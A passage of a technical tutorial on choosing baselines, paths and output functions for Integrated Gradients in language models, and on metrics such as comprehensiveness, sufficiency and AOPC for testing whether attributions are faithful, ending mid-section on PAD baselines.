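# Choosing baselines and interpolation paths for gradient-based attribution in language models

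## What a path attribution computes and what has to be chosen

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For a language model, the parts are tokens, the words and pieces of words that a text is split into before the model processes it. The scores are usually shown by colouring some words in the text more strongly than others. They are useful for debugging. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) computed them for a network that classifies questions by the kind of answer they ask for, and found that the name "charles" was pushing questions towards the yes/no type.

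Integrated Gradients (IG) is the best-known path attribution method. These methods start from a baseline, a reference input that is supposed to carry no information, and add up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the actual input. The general formula doesn't specify which baseline or path to use, and neither choice is obvious for text.

### From tokens to one number and its gradient

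Each token in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. Every later step is arithmetic on real numbers. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, write out these steps for a model that generates text. The model maps the embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_T$ to a hidden state $y$ at the last position. A matrix $W$ turns $y$ into the logits $z = Wy$, one raw score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A classifier ends the same way, with one logit per class.

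Gradient-based attribution explains a single number $F$, which the user has to choose. $F$ is usually the logit or probability of the class or token that the model predicted. The gradient of $F$ gives how fast $F$ changes when each embedding coordinate changes slightly.

Using the gradient itself as the attribution can miss an input's effect on the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ equals $u$ when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised $f$ by 1.

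This flattening is called saturation, and it is common in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled images from black to full brightness and tracked the output of Inception, an image classifier. For most images, the score of the top class had flattened by about a fifth of full brightness. The scores before the softmax flattened too, so using the logit instead of the probability does not solve the problem.

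They found the same pattern in a small recurrent language model. After the words "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. The gradient score of "more" was −0.0009, which is close to zero and negative, although an English reader would expect "more" to make "than" more likely. IG gave "more" a score of 0.6609, and its scores for the four words added up to 0.5322, close to the full probability. This is only one example, and it relies on a reader's sense of which words should matter, but it shows that a gradient at the end point can reveal little about a prediction the model already makes with some confidence.

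### Integrated Gradients

IG avoids the flat spot by averaging gradients over the whole way from the baseline to the input. Let $x$ now stand for all the coordinates of all the token embeddings in one long list, and $x'$ for the same list at the baseline. The score of coordinate $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

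The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path travelled. The formula multiplies the distance the coordinate moved by the average slope along the path. For $f$ above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in $f$.

Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a neural network, so implementations replace it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

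$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Each point requires one forward and one backward pass through the model. On the toy function, five points give a sum of 0.8 and fifty-one give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

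A path attribution gives one score per coordinate, so a sentence of 20 tokens with 768-dimensional embeddings has 15,360 scores, far too many to look at. The standard step is to add up the coordinate scores of each token, as Sanyal and Ren (2021) describe for sentences in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*. The sum can be positive or negative. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies IG inside models that generate text by filling in masked positions, interprets a positive sum as a token driving the model towards its target and a negative one as a token suppressing it. The token scores add up to the same total as the coordinate scores.

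Other ways of collapsing the coordinates lose one or both of these properties. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean with the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squares. The mean is the sum divided by the embedding's dimension, so it ranks tokens in the same order as the sum. The norm can rank them differently. A token with two coordinate scores of +3 and −3 gets about 4.2 from the norm but 0 from the sum, where the scores cancel. People who prefer norms regard this cancellation as a loss of information, and Liu and colleagues use the $L_2$ norm even for their version of IG. The "IG scores" in two papers may therefore be different quantities computed from the same integral.

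The choice of $F$ matters about as much. Write $p_c$ for the probability of the target token $c$ and $z_c$ for its logit. Then

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_c = p_c\, \nabla \log p_c .$$

At any single point, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the factor $p_c$, so they rank tokens the same way. Along a path, $p_c$ changes and the probability version gives more weight to the stretches where $p_c$ is high, so the rankings can differ. Nguyen (2026) measured this difference in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* by running IG on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open text generator, over 120 short questions and comparing how each choice of $F$ ranked the prompt tokens. On a scale where 1 means the same order, agreement was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between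 log-probability and probability.

There are decent arguments for and against attributing a raw logit. *GAUGE* (2026), a paper on classifying incomplete multimodal data, favours the logit because the softmax multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the model grows confident. But *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a rise in one raw logit doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour. It proposes subtracting the average logit of the vocabulary first, or explaining the difference between two logits. Either option removes the arbitrary constant and avoids the softmax.

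### Any path will do, and they disagree

Nothing in the idea requires a straight line. Let $\gamma(t)$ be any continuous, piecewise smooth curve with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. This is the definition that Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, use, and the path method that belongs to $\gamma$ gives coordinate $i$ the score

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt .$$

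The integrand is the slope in direction $i$ times the rate at which coordinate $i$ changes. When $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$, that rate is constant and the formula reduces to IG.

Now add up the scores of all the coordinates. By the chain rule, the sum of the integrands is the rate at which $F$ itself changes as the point moves along the curve. Integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so

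$$\sum_i A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\gamma(t)\big)\cdot \gamma'(t)\, dt = F(x) - F(x') .$$

This is the fundamental theorem for line integrals, and the property is known in the attribution literature as completeness. It is the main appeal of path methods, because it means that the scores are in the units of the output and account for all of the change. But the right-hand side depends only on the two end points, so every path from the same baseline satisfies completeness. Checking it can therefore help detect a badly computed integral, but not choose which path to integrate along.

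The theorem also requires $F$ to be continuous. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few out of many sub-networks, and a small move in embedding space can switch the selection. The output then jumps, and the gradients on either side do not reflect the jump. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, Nguyen found a median gap between the summed scores and the true change of 56 per cent at 20 steps, 121 per cent at 50 and 47 per cent at 200. When he froze the selection the model had made for the real input, the gap fell from 37 per cent at 50 steps to 17 per cent at 200. Away from the real input, however, the frozen model is not quite the model that people use.

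The function $F = x_1 x_2$ shows how much the choices matter. It crudely represents two words that affect the output only in combination. At the input $(1, 1)$, $F = 1$. The slope of $F$ is $x_2$ in direction 1 and $x_1$ in direction 2.

The attribution scores for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ depend on the path taken from the baseline $(0, 0)$. On the straight path, both coordinates equal $t$ at time $t$, so each input's score is $\int_0^1 t\, dt = 1/2$. If $x_1$ moves first while $x_2$ stays at 0, the slope in direction 1 is 0 throughout, so $x_1$ scores 0. When $x_2$ then moves with $x_1$ fixed at 1, the slope in direction 2 is 1, so $x_2$ scores 1. Reversing the order swaps the two scores.

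If the baseline is $(-1, -1)$ instead, the baseline output is $(-1)\times(-1) = 1$, the same as at the input, so there is no change to divide between the coordinates. On the straight line, each coordinate equals $2t - 1$ and changes at rate 2, so each score is $\int_0^1 2(2t - 1)\, dt = 0$. Moving $x_1$ first gives −2 for $x_1$ and +2 for $x_2$, which also add up to zero.

| Baseline | Path | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
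|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | −2 | 2 | 0 |

All four rows have the same model, input and output, and none contains a mistake. Each row is the answer to a slightly different question about how the output came to differ from a reference. The user chooses the question, often without noticing, by picking the baseline and the path.

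Sundararajan and colleagues discuss $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value and so the one that limits the output. Averaging over the two orders of moving one variable at a time gives each variable 1/2. They call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". They justify the straight line instead by its simplicity and by axioms, which are formal conditions such as treating interchangeable inputs alike.

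If a path runs entirely through a region where a ReLU unit outputs zero, every gradient on it is zero, so IG returns zero for every input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) counts this as a failure of the method. That seems only partly right, because the output is the same at both ends of such a path and zero is therefore the correct total. A user who expected something else has mostly learnt that the baseline was a poor choice.

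### Why text is harder than images

A photograph at half brightness is still a photograph, and an image classifier's training data probably included dark ones. Text has no equivalent, because the vocabulary is finite and its embeddings are scattered points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A straight line from the embedding of PAD, the token that fills up short sequences, to that of "good" almost surely passes through no other token's embedding. Sanyal and Ren object to IG on this basis. Training fits the model to the embeddings of real tokens, so gradients at points far from any token may be weak evidence of how the model handles language.

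Sundararajan and colleagues addressed this objection in 2016, before it was applied to text, for a network that takes molecules as input. The scaled-down inputs described no possible molecule. They replied that the network's operations treat every input as a real number anyway, and they speculated that scaling an input up from a suitable baseline activates the units that produce the prediction one after another. This is a reason to expect the gradients along the path to be meaningful, but it is not evidence that they are.

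Better evidence comes from *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models on blends of two embeddings. For points between "apples" and "bananas", which match no token, Llama 3's answer to whether the thing was red changed smoothly from "yes" to "no". It still classified every blend as a fruit, and it gave "green" as the most common colour for blends in the middle. So the space between words is not simply noise to the model, and the strongest version of the discreteness argument looks wrong.

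This result gives IG only limited support, because Marro and colleagues blended two similar nouns and left the rest of the sentence intact, whereas IG moves every token at once. Near the start of IG's path, all the token vectors are close to the baseline and almost identical. The green fruit is also awkward for IG, because the model's behaviour at that point was coherent but matched neither word, and a path integral would still add the gradient there to the score of "apples".

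How serious this is may depend on the type of model. Encoder classifiers such as BERT process the whole text at once and return one set of class scores, and many of them learned in training to treat a MASK token as a hidden word. Text generators such as Llama produce one token at a time, so there is a new output to explain at every step, and the inputs include the model's own earlier tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that these models are usually trained without a token that means "no information here".

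### What the user has to choose

Once $F$ and the way of collapsing coordinates are settled, four choices remain. The first is the baseline, which can be a vector of zeros, the embedding of PAD or MASK, or something built for the purpose. It determines the change in output to be divided among the scores. The second is the path, which can be straight or can bend to pass near real words, usually on condition that each coordinate moves in only one direction. The third is whether the word embeddings move from baseline to input together, as in IG, or one at a time. The fourth is the number of steps, which trades accuracy against computing time and depends on the other choices. For a sentence of 30 tokens, 50 steps require 50 gradient computations if all the embeddings move together and 1,500 if each has its own path.

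## Measuring whether an attribution is faithful

Researchers mostly compare path methods by changing the input and recording how the output changes, because completeness can't show which baseline or path gives better scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists the completeness gap among the faithfulness measures in use but notes that methods built to satisfy completeness pass this test trivially.

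### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

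They also argue that human ratings can't measure faithfulness, since people would need to understand the model to judge an explanation of it, and anyone who did wouldn't need the explanation. Checking an attribution against words that annotators marked as important doesn't measure faithfulness either. A model can reach the right answer in a way people wouldn't expect, and a faithful attribution should then differ from the annotators' choices.

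An attribution can be plausible, meaning that it agrees with human judgment, without being faithful to the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven datasets with human-marked evidence. It compared a model's attention weights with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of a text. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the human evidence (0.417 against 0.280 for LIME), but deleting LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence more (by 0.187, against 0.129 for attention). *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found correlations below 0.04 between overlap with human evidence and its own faithfulness score in three text generators. So when Sanyal and Ren asked annotators which highlighted sentences best justified a prediction, they were measuring plausibility.

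Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* allows for this by including a tolerance in its definition. An attribution is faithful for a given family of input changes if its scores predict the effects of those changes within the tolerance, and if the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. The common metrics test a version of the first condition, but they often use changes that the training didn't cover.

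### The removal metrics

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the text $x$. Let $r$ be the $k$ per cent of tokens with the highest attribution scores, and $x \setminus r$ the text without them. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

Higher comprehensiveness is better because removing the important tokens should lower $p$, and lower sufficiency is better because keeping only those tokens should leave $p$ nearly unchanged. Here $p$ is always the probability of the class predicted for the full text, even if the model predicts a different class for the shortened text.

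Log-odds, the third metric in many path studies, keeps the text's length and puts a filler in place of the top tokens. With $x^{(k)}$ for the altered text,

$$\mathrm{log\text{-}odds} = \log \frac{p(x^{(k)})}{p(x)},$$

and lower is better. Despite the name, this is a ratio of probabilities, not of odds. Studies average all three metrics over many texts.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids relying on a single $k$. It averages the drop over a series of growing removals $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_K$:

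$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[p(x) - p(x \setminus r_j)\big].$$

DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, and include a step with nothing removed in their average. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, remove one token at a time until none is left. They start from the highest score for their version of comprehensiveness and from the lowest for their version of sufficiency.

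Suppose a model assigns the sentence "the film was truly gorgeous" a 0.95 probability of being positive (all probabilities here are invented). One attribution ranks the words "gorgeous", "truly", "film", "was", "the", and a second reverses that order. Deleting the words one after another in the first order lowers the probability to 0.60, 0.56, 0.53, 0.52 and finally 0.50, when the text is empty. Deleting them in the second order lowers it to 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.50. The top 20 per cent of five words is one word, and replacing only that word with a filler lowers the probability to 0.57 for "gorgeous" and 0.93 for "the".

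| Metric | "gorgeous" ranked first | "the" ranked first | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, 20% | 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 | higher |
| Sufficiency, 20% | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.52 = 0.43 | lower |
| Log-odds, 20% | ln(0.57/0.95) = −0.51 | ln(0.93/0.95) = −0.02 | lower |
| AOPC comprehensiveness, word by word | 0.41 | 0.11 | higher |

Anyone reimplementing these metrics should check the signs. In the paper that introduced Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG), Sanyal and Ren print comprehensiveness as $p(x^{(k)}) - p(x)$, the reverse of the ERASER formula, but say that higher is better. By that formula, "gorgeous" would score −0.35, lower than "the". Their tables contain positive scores for the methods whose top words matter most by log-odds, so they almost certainly computed the ERASER version. Such errors are common. For example, *Explanation Bias is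 a Product* (2025) prints the standard formulas but swaps the two metrics when it describes them in prose.

The metrics can also rank explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares sufficiency and comprehensiveness with infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict output changes under random perturbations. It argues that when the rankings differ, the choice of criterion partly determines which explanation is judged most faithful, so that choice is not neutral.

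### Removal creates strange inputs

Cutting the best adjectives from a review, or replacing a fifth of its words with MASK, produces an input unlike most of a classifier's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain why this matters in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a single trained model, the replacement plainly caused the fall in confidence. They therefore reject earlier critics' claim that nobody can tell whether confidence fell because information was missing or because the input was odd.

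When a test alters an input so that it no longer resembles the training data, the model's output may depend on more than what the model learned. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then tests an attribution by replacing the word with MASK. Every altered input is now the same lone MASK token, which never occurred in the task's training data. The model still returns a probability for it, but that probability depends largely on the initial weights and the training settings. The attribution's score therefore depends on them too, although people expect it to depend on what the model learned about words.

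One study measured how unfamiliar different replacements for removed tokens are to a model by removing random tokens and recording the loss of accuracy. It trained ten copies each of BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on two datasets, and removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens in five ways. The two best were using the MASK token and setting the attention mask to zero, which stops the rest of the model from reading the removed positions. Replacing tokens with a vector of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than MASK did for BERT on short film-review sentences. Deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask did for RoBERTa. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model and averaging the predictions was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method.

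This problem should affect sufficiency more than comprehensiveness, because at $k = 20$ sufficiency removes 80 per cent of the text, while comprehensiveness removes 20 per cent.

Their remedy is to add a second copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, improved accuracy on reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points, and nearly erased the differences between fillers. On a dataset of sentence pairs, a search that tried many random token sets and kept the best one reached a sufficiency of −1.54 points on ordinary models. These fragments made the model slightly more confident than the full text did. On the retrained models, the same search reached only 15.38, so much of the first result was probably due to the strangeness of the fragments. IG, with MASK as its baseline, scored a much worse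 43.76 on the ordinary models, but the comparison is unfair because the search optimises the metric directly and IG does not.

Besides the lost accuracy, retraining has the drawback that the explained model is no longer the original one. Basu and Chakraborty raise this objection against a later method that also fine-tunes the model on altered inputs. It matters for audits because someone auditing a deployed classifier needs to know about that classifier rather than a retrained version. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) lists among recent refinements a milder fix that perturbs the tokens' representations instead of removing whole tokens.

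### When the filler is also the baseline

Testing path methods by replacing words with a filler has a further problem, because the result depends on whether the baseline matches the filler. Suppose a linear model computes $F = x_1 + 2x_2$, where each word is represented by one number, and the input is $(3, 2)$. With baseline $b$ for both words, IG attributes $3 - b$ to the first word and $2(2 - b)$ to the second. Replacing only the first word with a filler $c$ lowers $F$ by $3 - c$, and replacing only the second lowers it by $2(2 - c)$. If $c = b$, the attributions equal these drops exactly.

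| Baseline or filler value | Word 1: IG score, and drop when replaced | Word 2: IG score, and drop when replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients (IG) with baseline 0 ranks the second word first, and a test that replaces words with 0 supports this ranking. When the test replaces words with 2 instead, replacing the second word doesn't change the output, and baseline 2 scores better. Each baseline therefore scores better on the test that uses the same value as the replacement.

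In a real network the advantage is only partial, because IG takes gradients at points where all the words have moved together, while the test replaces just some of them. It may still be large enough to decide a comparison of baselines. It is easy to find evaluations where the baseline and filler overlap. Edin and colleagues use MASK as both the baseline for IG and the filler in AOPC, except for GPT-2, where they use the end-of-sequence token for both. Sanyal and Ren start IG from PAD and describe the filler in log-odds as "zero padding", which could mean PAD's embedding or a vector of zeros. The overlap matters less in a comparison of two paths with the same baseline, since both benefit from it.

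### How much to remove, and what counts as a high score

Most path studies follow Sanyal and Ren in removing 20 per cent of the tokens. In Sanyal and Ren's results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, IG and DIG score the same on log-odds with the top 5 per cent of tokens removed, and differ only as that share grows.

Basu and Chakraborty give a clearer example, using German text and GPT-2. They score an attribution by the percentage of random token sets that its top tokens beat. With 10 per cent of the tokens kept, gradients scored 54.5 and attention weights 47.2. With 50 per cent kept, gradients fell to 42.0 and attention weights rose to 66.6. The method a study recommended would therefore depend on which of these shares it used.

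Redundant words are one reason for such reversals. If either "gorgeous" or "seductive" is enough for a positive verdict, deleting one of them changes nothing, but deleting both changes a lot. Averaging over different shares of deleted words helps, but the average still depends on how the model combines words. Edin and colleagues show this with small models whose best possible ordering they can find. No ordering gets an AOPC comprehensiveness above 0.6 when the output needs only one word of each pair, while the best ordering reaches 0.925 when it needs both.

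Even a perfect attribution can score badly if the model spreads its reliance over many words. Edin and colleagues take two linear models with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2), where the true contributions are simply the weights. Ranking the inputs by them gives an AOPC comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. They therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any ordering can reach on that model and text:

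$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}} .$$

Both perfect attributions now score 1. (The equation in the paper subtracts the maximum in the numerator, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the minimum, as here.) Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering, so for longer texts the paper uses a search that keeps only the most promising ones. This search took about a minute for BERT on a 100-token text.

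The correction matters much more for comparing models than for comparing path methods on one model. Rankings of attribution methods before and after the correction had an agreement of 0.81 to 0.99 across five datasets, where 1 means the rankings were identical. For rankings of models, agreement ranged from 0.25 to 1.

### Planting the answer

All the removal metrics infer which tokens matter from the model's response to damaged text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) instead inserted new tokens that determined the label regardless of the rest of the text, so they knew beforehand which tokens mattered. They used three two-way classification datasets (short film-review sentences, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity) and enlarged each by a fifth with altered examples containing these tokens. In the simplest version, one token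 determined the label. In the second, that token counted only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

Two checks confirmed that the models used the planted tokens. Models trained on the enlarged data scored at least 99.7 per cent on a test set in which every example had a shortcut. Models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same set, which is chance, so nothing else in those texts could have helped. Bastings and colleagues then computed an attribution's precision as the fraction of a shortcut's k planted tokens that it ranked among its top k, where k was one or two.

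Their main grid for IG has eight settings, which combine a zero or MASK baseline, 100 or 1,000 steps, and the logit or the probability as $F$. They also report results for PAD baselines. The table averages their BERT results over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Attribution on BERT | Steps | Mean precision | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline, logit or probability | 100 or 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.29–0.59 |
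| IG, MASK baseline, logit | 100 or 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.47–0.99 |
| IG, MASK baseline, probability | 100 | 0.43 | 0.27–0.80 |
| IG, MASK baseline, probability | 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.28–0.80 |
| IG, PAD baseline, logit | 100 or 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.14–0.79 |
| IG, PAD baseline, probability | 100 or 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.10–0.81 |
| Plain gradient, $L_2$ norm | none | 0.98 | 0.87–1.00 |

The baseline and the choice of $F$ mattered much more than the number of steps. Extra steps helped only when $F$ was the probability, and mainly on the shortcut that needs a second token as context. With the zero baseline, IG matched the product of the embedding and the gradient at the input to two decimals in all nine cases, so the path contributed nothing. The PAD baseline had the best single-token result on short sentences and some of the worst results elsewhere.

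In the last row, a plain gradient with no baseline and no path beat every version of IG. Much of the gap probably comes from how each method collapses a token's coordinates into one score. IG here sums the signed coordinates, while the winning gradient takes their norm. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the signed gradient coordinates instead, precision on BERT fell to about 0.42, below IG with MASK and the logit. The study did not try IG with a norm, which would be the most useful comparison.

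The ranking does not hold for other models either. On an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, IG with a zero baseline, applied to the logit, averaged 0.88, while the gradient norm averaged 0.61. These figures all come from a single training run per model. The planted tokens are also unusually clear cues, so a method that finds them may do worse when the evidence is spread over a long review.

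### Comparing with chance and across fillers

Deleting almost any words can lower a model's confidence, so a high comprehensiveness score may depend little on which words the attribution ranked highest. DeYoung and colleagues reported scores for random orderings as a reference. On one of their datasets, attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.583 and random orderings had 0.487. Lower is better, so attention did worse than chance.

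Basu and Chakraborty built this comparison into a test for every text. They keep the top 20 per cent of the tokens, apply one way of removing the rest, and measure the retained signal as

$$\mathrm{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)},$$

where $s$ is the prediction score, $x_r$ the altered text and $\varnothing$ an empty input. They repeat this for 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the attribution beats, so 50 per cent is chance.

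Tokens can be removed by deletion or by retrieval infill, which replaces each token with one from other texts in the dataset, excluding words on a list of label giveaways. In one example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.78 and an empty input scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72 under deletion and 0.61 under infill. Measured as the score above that of the empty input, the two words retain 79 per cent of the signal under deletion and 39 per cent under infill. The win rate is 92 per cent under deletion and 68 per cent under infill.

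The main experiment covered seven generative language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English tasks, and two attribution methods, attention weights and plain gradients. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50 per cent, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In several examples, the gradient method selected the opening "a" of a sentence and none of the adjectives.

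Changing the removal method moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55 per cent threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where attention won 86.4 per cent of comparisons under deletion and 42.6 per cent under infill. Gradients stayed at about 83 per cent under both, so attention ranked slightly ahead under deletion and far behind under infill. Infill is also imperfect because the borrowed words can carry some signal about the label, so neither method gives a definitive figure.

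The evidence on IG in this study is thin. Basu and Chakraborty left it out of the larger generators for lack of memory and ran it only on BERT, where they describe its results as strong. However, it ranked second of four methods on short film-review sentences and last on long reviews, and it did not significantly beat chance on any individual text in any of five datasets. This last result is weaker evidence against IG than it seems, because the test is strict. With 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and after their correction for multiple tests, roughly a tenth of the texts must reach that value before any text counts as significant. A method that clearly beat chance on 5 per cent of texts would therefore also have no significant results.

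### A protocol for comparing baselines and paths

1. Fix the model, the output $F$ and the way of collapsing coordinates before varying anything else. Otherwise a difference between a sum and a norm can pass for a difference between paths.

2. Score every attribution with several fillers. For BERT-type classifiers, MASK, the attention mask and deletion are sensible choices. Include at least one filler that no competing method uses as its baseline, and lay out the results as a grid of baselines against fillers. A baseline that wins only with its own filler has not earned a recommendation. Text generators need their own choice of fillers, since PAD as a filler can cut win rates on GPT-2 to a fraction of those under deletion.

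3. Compare each attribution with random token sets of the same size, on the same texts and with the same filler. Fifty sets per text are enough for an average win rate, but significance tests on individual texts need many more.

4. Repeat the comparison at several shares, such as 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and print the whole curve. An average can hide a reversal. Normalise the scores if the comparison runs across models.

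5. Plant a cue if retraining is possible, and run both of Bastings and colleagues' checks before trusting the result. At least one cue should need two tokens, because success on single tokens often fails to carry over.

6. If retraining is not possible, use pairs of texts with a known difference. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) takes sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and deletes that word. Removing a positive word should lower the positive score, so the right direction is known in advance. A test that misses even this effect is too weak to show that an attribution is unfaithful.

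## Choosing the baseline token

A path attribution divides the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline among the input tokens, so the choice of baseline determines what the scores explain. In the earlier example, "the film was truly gorgeous" has an invented 0.95 probability of being positive. If the baseline is five PAD tokens and gets 0.50, the scores for the five words add up to 0.45 and explain why the model rates the sentence above padding. If the baseline is "the film was truly dull" and gets 0.04, the total is 0.91, all of which goes to "gorgeous" because no other word differs between the baseline and the input.

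*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the reference among the assumptions that authors should report with their scores, since an attribution has no meaning without one. These are the main candidates for text:

| Baseline | What it stands for | Did the model meet it in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | No word content | No, unless PAD's embedding happens to be zero |
| PAD | An unused position | Yes, but the attention mask normally hides it |
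| UNK | A word outside the vocabulary | Yes, though rarely if the model splits rare words into pieces |
| MASK | A hidden word, to infer from its neighbours | Yes in BERT's general training, usually not in training for the task |
| Mean embedding | The average vocabulary entry | No |
| Many real texts, with the scores averaged | Typical text from the data | Yes, or text much like it |
| One contrasting sentence | A specific alternative | Yes, or text much like it |

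### Zero vectors

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a zero vector as the baseline embedding for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a completely unimportant word would, in the limit, have a zero embedding. They concede that a text made of zero vectors isn't a valid input, whereas a black image is valid and also looks empty to people.

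Their text models were a convolutional question classifier and an LSTM translator. The argument is weaker for BERT, which adds a position vector to each word embedding and then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the sum to a standard size. If the word embedding shrinks to zero, the model still receives the position vector at full strength, so a small norm matters only relative to the position vector. This may be one reason IG with zero vectors found the tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted much more often on an LSTM than on BERT, although the two models differ in many other ways.

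De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object more generally that replacing inputs with zeros assumes that the zero vector carries no information. They instead learn a replacement vector, along with small classifiers that decide which tokens it replaces. Training replaces as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. The learned vector could also serve as a baseline for IG, but each model would need its own. It would be uninformative only in a narrow sense, because it is trained to preserve the output when it replaces dispensable tokens, whereas IG replaces every word with the baseline at once.

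### PAD, UNK and MASK

The attention mask normally stops the model from attending to PAD tokens, but a PAD baseline puts them at positions the model does attend to. The model may never have been trained on inputs that use PAD tokens as content.

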